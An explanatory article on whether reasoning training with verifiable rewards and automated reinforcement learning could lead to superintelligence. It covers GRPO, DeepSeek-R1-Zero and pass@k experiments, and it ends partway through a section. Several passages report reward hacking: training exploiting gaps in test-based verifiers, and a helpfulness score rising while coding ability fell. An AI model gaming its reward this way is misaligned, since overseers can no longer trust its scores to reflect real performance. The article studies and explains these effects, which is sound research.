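# Can reasoning training and automated reinforcement learning lead to artificial superintelligence?

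## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Reasoning training is a method for improving language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, have it write out its reasoning, and adjust it to make the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more common. OpenAI's o1, which appeared as a preview in September 2024, made the method famous. Automated reinforcement learning extends the method by having machines do parts of the training that people used to do, such as writing the problems or running the experiments. Some researchers think the combination leads to artificial superintelligence, either directly or through AI systems that design their own successors. Others expect its gains to be limited to problems with checkable answers, or expect it to become too expensive to continue.

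### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in "practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and whether it runs on one computer, a network of computers or even cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they do many other things worse than a single brain does, such as holding a real-time conversation.

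The key phrase in the definition is "practically every field". AlphaGo plays Go better than any human but does nothing else. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, explicitly rules out AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as superintelligences because each is superhuman in only one domain.

They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Their standard for superintelligence is higher than Bostrom's. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and must do it perhaps ten times faster. A system could meet Bostrom's standard and fall far short of this one, so two people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may be using different definitions.

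### One arithmetic problem

Take the question "What is 17 × 24?", whose answer is 408.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which it uses to turn text into a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, engineers run enormous amounts of text through the model and slightly adjust the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. Given "17 × 24 =", a base model may well continue with the correct answer, 408. It may also continue with a wrong answer, such as 398, or with another question, as on a worksheet, since all of these are plausible text.

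Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from that base model and treats it as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in a given situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Suppose the model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and the sum is 408. These intermediate lines are its chain of thought. The model then puts its final answer between agreed markers, separate from the reasoning, so that a program called the verifier can find it. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) describes a typical format. The verifier compares the answer with the known one and returns a reward. In the common scheme set out in *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The whole run, from question to reward, is one episode.

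Now let the model try eight times, and let three of the attempts end in 408. Training changes the weights so that those three texts become more likely relative to the five failures, and then the cycle starts again with other questions. At this stage nobody shows the model how to multiply. The quantity that training tries to raise is

J(θ) = E[R(o, y)]

where θ stands for the weights, o for the text the model produces, y for the known answer, R for the reward, and E for the average over questions and over the model's own attempts. With rewards of 1 and 0 this average is just the share of attempts that come out right. For our question it is 3/8, and training pushes it towards 1.

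Researchers also measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability 3/8, pass@1 is 37.5% but pass@8 is 1 − (5/8)⁸, about 98%. Such a model can already find the answer, but not reliably. Much of the dispute over whether RL teaches models anything new is about the gap between pass@1 and pass@k.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers were already using a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. RLVR keeps the general procedure but replaces the reward model with a function that checks answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, says this makes training less subjective and removes the need to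 collect human preferences. However, RLVR works for a narrower range of tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, computer code that must pass tests, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games with a winner.

Some verifiers are more reliable than others. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) separates exact verifiers, such as a compiler or a proof checker, from neural networks that only estimate whether an answer is correct. A model cannot get a bad proof past a proof checker, but a set of software tests can have gaps, and the survey warns that training will aggressively exploit them. In the arithmetic example, a careless checker that looked for "408" anywhere in the output would reward a model for listing every number up to a thousand. Even a careful checker checks only the final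 answer, so it would give full credit to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out.

Writing out the working takes more computation. An immediate "408" takes a token or two, while the worked version takes perhaps forty. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when answering, as opposed to the compute used to train it. Users can raise it by letting the model write for longer or make more attempts. Training can raise it too. According to *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), which draws on the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's work, large-scale RLVR leads models to write longer chains of thought, and their ability to solve complex problems improves substantially.

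### What machines can supply

In the example, people wrote the question and the answer key, and they devised the learning rule, which is the formula that converts rewards into changes to the model's weights. People also decided to run the training, read the results and chose what to try next. RL is automated to the extent that machines do these tasks.

Tasks are the easiest part to imagine automating, since a few lines of code can produce a million multiplication problems. Self-play is more useful because the tasks get harder as the player improves. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. To automate rewards, a program can compute the correct answers, or one model can grade another's work. To automate the learning rule, a search program can test many candidate formulas and keep the one that trains the best agents. Research is the largest job and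 includes the other three. AI agents doing this work propose changes to the training, write the code, run the experiments and judge the results.

In its older use, "AutoRL" means automating design choices in reinforcement learning, which is far more modest than building a machine that decides which research to do. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop trains an agent under fixed design choices, written as ζ. The outer loop varies ζ to maximise f(ζ, θ*), the final score of the agent with the weights θ* that the inner loop produced. ζ can in principle range from a single setting to an entire algorithm, and the survey also covers the design of tasks and network architectures. By far the most studied area, though, was tuning settings such as how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate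 one. Refaei Afshar, Vanschoren and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning*, cover formulating the problem, choosing the algorithm and tuning it, and hope to open RL to people without expertise in it.

### Two routes

On the direct route, developers keep training the system with RL on more kinds of tasks, and harder ones, until it is superhuman at nearly all of them. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay that predates the models of 2026, that the optimistic case depends entirely on RL being able to learn ever harder tasks. He says that training on mathematics and code took 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer at the time, while the problems people hoped to reach next would take 1 million to 100 million. An episode on one of those problems would contain many calls to the model and many actions on a computer,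 perhaps over hours or days, with a single reward at the end. In a scientific project, the learning rule would have to spread the credit for a success over millions of tokens, compared with forty in our multiplication example.

The indirect route has a narrower target: developers train systems to be good at AI research, and those systems build better successors, which do the same again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Bostrom described it in 1998 and added that artificial minds can copy skills from one another without repeating the training. An intelligence explosion is the strong version, in which the loop keeps accelerating even if other inputs, such as the number of chips, stop growing.

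In practice the routes overlap. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms. AI can improve itself through better code and designs, or through data, when one model's worked solutions become training material for the next. The third mechanism relies on division of labour among many AI agents. Improvement through data can happen inside an ordinary RL programme, with no AI researcher involved, and Genewein and colleagues think it may already be under way. They also discuss two pathways that the claim about RL does not depend on: a new paradigm that replaces today's methods, and large collectives of AI agents that are superintelligent only as a group.

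### The argument in six steps

Laid out in full, the case for superintelligence by way of reasoning training and automated RL runs as follows.

1. RL on checkable tasks raises a model's ability. This would be false, or at least much weaker, if training only made the model more reliable at what the base model could already do.
2. The gains continue as developers spend more compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 from better chips, times 2.5 from investment, times 3 from algorithms, rounded down). Growth in compute is no use if the returns flatten out.
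3. Machines can supply the tasks, the rewards and the methods. People cannot write and grade problems fast enough for training on this scale. Machine-made tasks may turn out trivial or impossible, however, and machine-made rewards may favour the wrong thing.
4. The skill carries over to work that no program can check, AI research included. A model might instead become a superb mathematician with mediocre judgement about which experiments are worth running.
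5. AI research done by AI sustains its own acceleration. Feedback can be real and still fall short of this: in the illustrative model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a loop too weak to sustain itself brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years, but it arrives only after 74.
6. The result is broad. A process that ran away in programming and chip design and left the system poor at politics or medicine would not have produced a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

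Each step can fail while the others hold. Models could keep improving at mathematics for years without getting better at work that has no answer key. AI systems could do most AI research, and progress could still slow down if each improvement took more effort to find than the last.

The two routes also depend on different items in the list. The direct route needs RL to extend to nearly every kind of work, but it doesn't need self-sustaining AI research, because people could keep running the training themselves. The indirect route can start with skill at AI research alone. It would probably fail if research judgement plateaued, but a plateau in legal argument would matter little because later systems might get past it.

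### The main positions

Optimists about the direct route think larger training runs and more domains will extend RL to harder and harder tasks, as they did in mathematics and code. Optimists about the indirect route expect AI research to be one of the first kinds of work automated, and they expect progress to speed up sharply after that. Bostrom thought in 1998 that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI, though in a 2008 postscript he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

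One group of doubters expects improvement to stall or go wrong once no one can reliably score work beyond the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and regard it as unsolved. Another group expects the demand for money, energy, chips and research effort to grow faster than AI can ease it. A third thinks current methods lack a necessary ingredient. Lambert, in Interconnects, leans slightly towards pessimism about RL on very long tasks and says that true continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from its own experience, would take a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a more basic limit, that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones.

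Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's recipe is not yet enough even for AGI, but they think gradual additions may get it there. They do not rule out that progress will keep accelerating, or that current methods will reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

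## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and how reasoning is trained

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and published its results but not its method. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), relied heavily on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12% on the 2024 exams (an appendix to the announcement gives 9.3%). o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per question, 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

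OpenAI credited a large-scale RL algorithm that it did not describe, and showed that accuracy rose with both training compute and thinking time. It hid the raw chains of thought and gave users a summary. Its reasons included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look presentable. People preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks.

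Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published the missing training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) and released the weights of two models, R1-Zero and R1. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature that September, added training details and revised some scores. R1-Zero is the purer experiment because DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. The team suspected that imitation would limit the model to human ways of reasoning and keep it from finding better ones.

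### The training loop

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion weights that it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to put markers around its reasoning and its answer, but no advice on how to reason.

According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek's reasoning dataset contained about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

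In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program scored all 512 for correctness and added an equally weighted reward for using the markers properly. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as judges here because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them during large-scale RL.

Next comes the learning rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. If G answers to one question receive rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

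Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of eight in which two answers are right, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the two right answers and lowers that of the six wrong ones. Had six been right and two wrong, the sizes would swap, with +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. The rarer outcome always gets the bigger push.

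Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer follows a wrong approach for half a page before recovering, training reinforces the wrong approach along with the recovery.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is meant to be more precise. It trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This prediction is hard when the model may later retract what it has written, and the second network takes up memory and compute. GRPO uses the group average instead. Its advantage over PPO is mostly practical. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

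DeepSeek had already tried more elaborate methods, with disappointing results. Rewarding each step of the reasoning required a definition of a step and a reliable way to judge one, and DeepSeek had neither. Tree search, which had worked for AlphaGo, was difficult to apply because a text can continue in an enormous number of ways.

The last part of the loop limits how far the model moves. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and made 16 updates from them, so by the final update the model was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio

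ρ = (probability of the answer under the new weights) / (probability under the weights that wrote it)

and for each answer maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

The function clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising a right answer's probability by more than 20% does not increase the training objective any further. Guo and colleagues set ε to 10 in R1's first RL stage, a very loose limit. They report that low values of ε stop many tokens from contributing to learning, while high values can make training unstable.

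D measures the current model's distance from a reference copy, and β, which was 0.001, sets the size of the penalty for that distance. Every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but set no fixed limit on how far it could end up from where it began.

### Why difficulty matters

If all eight answers in a group are right, the mean reward is 1, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so in practice the software has to avoid dividing by it.) The advantages are also zero when all eight answers are wrong. In both cases, the model has used as much compute as it would for a mix of right and wrong answers, but has learned nothing about which answers to prefer.

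Larger groups help only up to a point. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one right answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, under 2% of groups will, and nearly all the attempts are wasted. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied this kind of training to a range of base models, also found in experiments that training fails unless the difficulty of the questions closely matches what the base model can find by exploring.

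R1-Zero's progress fits this pattern. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, it soon reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% during training. Questions that are useful early in training may become useless later, so a person or an automated system has to keep supplying harder ones.

### What R1-Zero could do

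R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, with one attempt per question, started at 15.6%. DeepSeek reported a final score of 71.0% in the January version of its paper and 77.9% in the Nature version. The Nature figure is better to use because it is later and peer-reviewed. The score with majority voting is 86.7% in both versions. The average human competitor scored 37.8%.

Leaked test questions probably don't explain most of R1-Zero's gain. DeepSeek removed pretraining texts that shared ten-word sequences with the test problems, but it concedes that this cannot catch paraphrases and that older benchmarks may have leaked. The 2024 AIME took place months before the base model's knowledge cutoff of July 2024, so its questions could have been in the training data. The 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is a cleaner test because it took place after the cutoff, and R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it.

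Results outside mathematics and science were mixed. In programming contests, R1-Zero was rated above about 80% of human competitors. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 43.2%, barely above the 42.0% of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base. DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long.

R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. Guo and colleagues attribute this wholly to the model's own adaptation, and the training didn't reward length directly. But they also report that engineers raised the cap on answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that step, so the higher cap may also have contributed. Training ended at step 10,400, after the model had written about 5.3 million answers.

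This training was cheap by industry standards. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Creating fine-tuning data for R1 cost another $10,000 and training R1 cost $82,000, for a total of $294,000. That total excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the very large model DeepSeek already had and used as its starting point, and has no entry for the preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

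### The "aha moment"

While working on an equation with nested square roots, a version of R1-Zero from partway through training squared both sides twice and reached a fourth-degree polynomial. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the beginning. DeepSeek-AI presented this as evidence that a model given only the right incentives works out advanced strategies by itself. The Nature version reports that ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

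*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested whether self-reflection was already present before RL by giving DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH questions with DeepSeek's own instruction. The base model produced a fair amount of self-reflection, including the words "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero produced more on the same questions, but the reflection did not necessarily correlate with higher accuracy.

Other experiments also found that reflection increased during RL training, but they differ on when it appeared. In *Logic-RL* (2025), reflection and verification were visible by the tenth training step, and the associated words became steadily more common over 1,800 steps, with no sudden jump. *SRPO* (2025) found little checking or backtracking early in training and clear growth later. The two used different training set-ups, which may explain the difference. Both results are compatible with the behaviour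 having existed before RL.

DeepSeek's own supplement adds to the evidence that the model inherited its reasoning behavior from pretraining. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had been trained on many examples of worked reasoning, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces the word "wait" through the pretraining and later branches of one base model to find where it enters. It notes that recent reports of self-verification emerging in a trillion-parameter model omit how often the base model produced the same marker.

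GRPO can raise the probability only of answers that the model has written, so some reflection must have been present already or turned up by chance. RL made it much more common, but the size of the increase is uncertain. DeepSeek counted reflective words while answers were growing several times longer, and length alone could explain a good part of the five- to sevenfold rise. The spike in "wait" is also hard to interpret because it came close to the point where engineers doubled the length limit. "Aha moment" is too dramatic a name for this. Word counts also can't show whether amplifying what a base model can already do amounts to new ability.

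### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at writing and general conversation, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

1. The team fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable chains of thought. Many began as correct R1-Zero answers, which DeepSeek-V3 rewrote in a conversational style and people checked.
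2. It ran the same kind of RL as before, with an added reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly reduced performance.
3. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. It ran RL again, with rules for checkable questions and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

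The table below gives scores that Guo and colleagues report after each stage. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 is a win rate on general requests, judged by another language model.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | IF-Eval (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
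| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scores barely higher than R1-Zero on the AIME and lower on GPQA. The extra stages mainly made it a usable product. Training on human-style examples in stage 1 lowered the AIME score by almost 19 points, most of which RL then recovered. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of that dataset, though it also fits the company's suspicion that imitation can hinder reasoning. In the supplement, DeepSeek warns that R1's conversational first-person reasoning mostly reflects choices by the company's engineers and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

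In stage 4, DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the judge. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people on any task that a verifier can judge effectively, however complex, but they say that extending pure RL to tasks without a reliable judge is an open problem.

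DeepSeek also tested how much the results depend on the base model. A 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL. The same base model scored 72.6% after simple fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. Smaller models seem to learn reasoning better by copying a strong reasoner than through their own RL. But there must first be a strong reasoner to copy, and DeepSeek concluded that further progress may still require more powerful base models and larger RL runs.

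### How the recipe has changed

OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and marked o1 as deprecated, but researchers have continued to build on DeepSeek's training loop. Much of the later work fixes problems in GRPO, and an outside researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1 "quite influential".

GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, for no very good reason. The division doubles every gap from the mean in a group that is half right, where the deviation is 0.5, but multiplies it by about four in a group with one right answer out of 16, where the deviation is 0.24. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops this division. It also drops a division by answer length, found in common versions of GRPO, that penalized each token of a long wrong answer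 less than each token of a short one and so encouraged rambling. DAPO, another revision from 2025, discards groups that are all right or all wrong and samples more questions until the batch is full of useful ones.

The training tasks have changed more than the formula. R1 could not use a search engine or even a calculator. Developers now also train models on long tasks in which the model uses tools. It writes a command, a program runs it, and the output is added to the text before the model continues. A coding task may involve dozens of commands before a test suite returns a single reward. GRPO still works in principle because it needs only a reward for each attempt, but one slow attempt can delay its whole group. Guo and colleagues therefore proposed running evaluations asynchronously, so that training does not have to wait for each one to finish.

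## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

DeepSeek's training loop can reinforce only answers that the model has already written. RL might therefore make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, without adding new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after RL, giving both up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

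### The pass@k test

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Pass@k with a large k therefore gives a rough picture of which problems a model can solve at all, which researchers call its reasoning boundary. The picture is rough because it can miss problems the model solves very rarely: at a success rate of 0.01%, pass@256 is only 2.5%.

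Nobody knows p exactly, so Yue and colleagues drew n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include no correct one. If RL teaches new abilities, the RL-trained model should stay ahead even at large k. If it only improves reliability, the base model should catch up.

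For mathematics, the team used base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion), along with RL-trained versions that other groups had released. The benchmarks ranged from school word problems to the AIME. The team also tested programming and questions about images, starting from models that had already been fine-tuned.

The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. A 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME questions from 2024 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained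 version solved 20, including just one that the base model had not solved.

To track the change during training, Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model themselves. They used GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested the model on those problems and on 821 unseen ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Unseen problems, pass@1 (%) | Unseen problems, pass@256 (%) |
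| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on unseen problems came in the first 150 training steps, when pass@256 had barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4 points. Five other RL algorithms finished with pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model, so RL often somewhat narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but not always.

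Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods do not produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model sets the limit. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, raised the whole pass@k curve. They limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether much more RL would eventually beat the base model. They also suggested that models might find new strategies by interacting with an environment over many turns. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that, without some outside source of exploration, RL mostly reweights what the model already produces.

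### Lucky answers

Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, so a high pass@1024 on this exam may be weak evidence that a model can solve the problems.

To address this problem, Yue and colleagues removed AIME questions that the model could sometimes get right without showing any work. On the 18 that remained, the base model still overtook the RL-trained one. The researchers also read the models' correct responses to the hardest questions. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six questions, and the RL-trained model had at least one for four.

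*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did the check on a larger scale. Its measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The study compared the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained using DAPO, and used a smaller reasoning model to judge each chain of thought several times. Under ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up, as before. Under the stricter measure, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 exam is better evidence because it took place after the base model's training data ended. RL made little difference on two easier competition benchmarks and none on Minerva.

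Wen and colleagues explain why RL can improve reasoning that the verifier doesn't check. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, and GRPO gives correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.46 and faulty reasoning −0.36. Training favours valid reasoning because it earns a reward more often. The argument fails for bad habits that usually produce the right answer. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model answered nearly all the easy training questions correctly after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

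This objection carries weight for the AIME results, though it depends on a fallible judge and one pair of models. It is much weaker for the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. But the programming evidence is also mixed. Wen and colleagues cite a report from AceReason-Nemotron's developers that this RL-trained model had a lasting lead over its starting model on recent programming problems.

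### Longer training

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short and too narrow. The best-known version comes from ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues that trained for longer and on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and ended before the model could really explore. ProRL reported new reasoning patterns after RL but also acknowledged a loss in capacity measured by pass@K. It therefore supports the claim that RL can produce something new, but doesn't show that the model can solve a wider range of problems overall.

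More training on the same problems can reduce coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two other benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The formula for pass@k explains much of this. If one of the model's eight attempts at a training problem succeeds, its success rate is roughly 1/8, and pass@256 is already so close to 100% that raising the success rate adds nothing measurable. Training still raises that rate, and it concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make rare solutions to other problems less likely. Under this account, average pass@256 can fall even when the model has made real gains on problems it previously couldn't solve.

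To look for those gains, the researchers tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. They found that a "non-trivial fraction" became solvable early in training, although more problems stopped being solvable than became solvable. Some of these changes must be due to luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.2% will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so it can look unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next.

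The other experiment is more convincing. The team updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With plain GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails, but here each wrong answer scored −1, which can push the model away from what it has just tried. When the team trained on problems with higher success rates, pass@256 fell, and the decline grew with the success rate. At least in this set-up, then, the choice of training problems determined whether the range of problems the model could solve grew or shrank.

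### Random rewards and the trouble with Qwen

All the results in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an unfortunate choice because that model can improve even when trained on meaningless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with GRPO but changed what the verifier rewarded. The gains below are in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

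| What training rewarded | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin flip) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math at random produced most of the improvement seen with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a habit from pretraining. The model often writes Python code while reasoning, even though it has no way to run it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. During training with spurious rewards, such as random ones, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

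A later explanation for the effect of random rewards involves GRPO's clip function. With a 20% limit, raising a token's probability from 0.1 to beyond 0.12 brings no further benefit, but a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Random rewards push probabilities both up and down, and clipping leaves more room for increases in tokens the model already favors.

Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly did not improve under spurious rewards, and some got worse. On the 2025 AIME, which was new to all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage over the other rewards, which changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

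Researchers still disagree about why random rewards improve some models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes two alternatives to the clipping explanation. One is memorization. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The other explanation is that stronger models improve under random rewards regardless of model family, and that the clipping effect is too small to matter.

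The prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that training an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of meaningless tokens had sharply different effects depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is therefore poor evidence that RL has taught it anything. The problem affects both sides of the debate, because Yue and colleagues also used Qwen for most of their comparisons, though they included a Llama model. If a base model has memorized the answers, its pass@256 will overstate its reasoning ability.

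### Teaching a model to combine skills

Invented tasks avoid the problem of memorized answers. For example, an experiment could start with a model that can reverse a string of letters and can shift each letter one place along the alphabet, then test whether RL can teach it to do one after the other.

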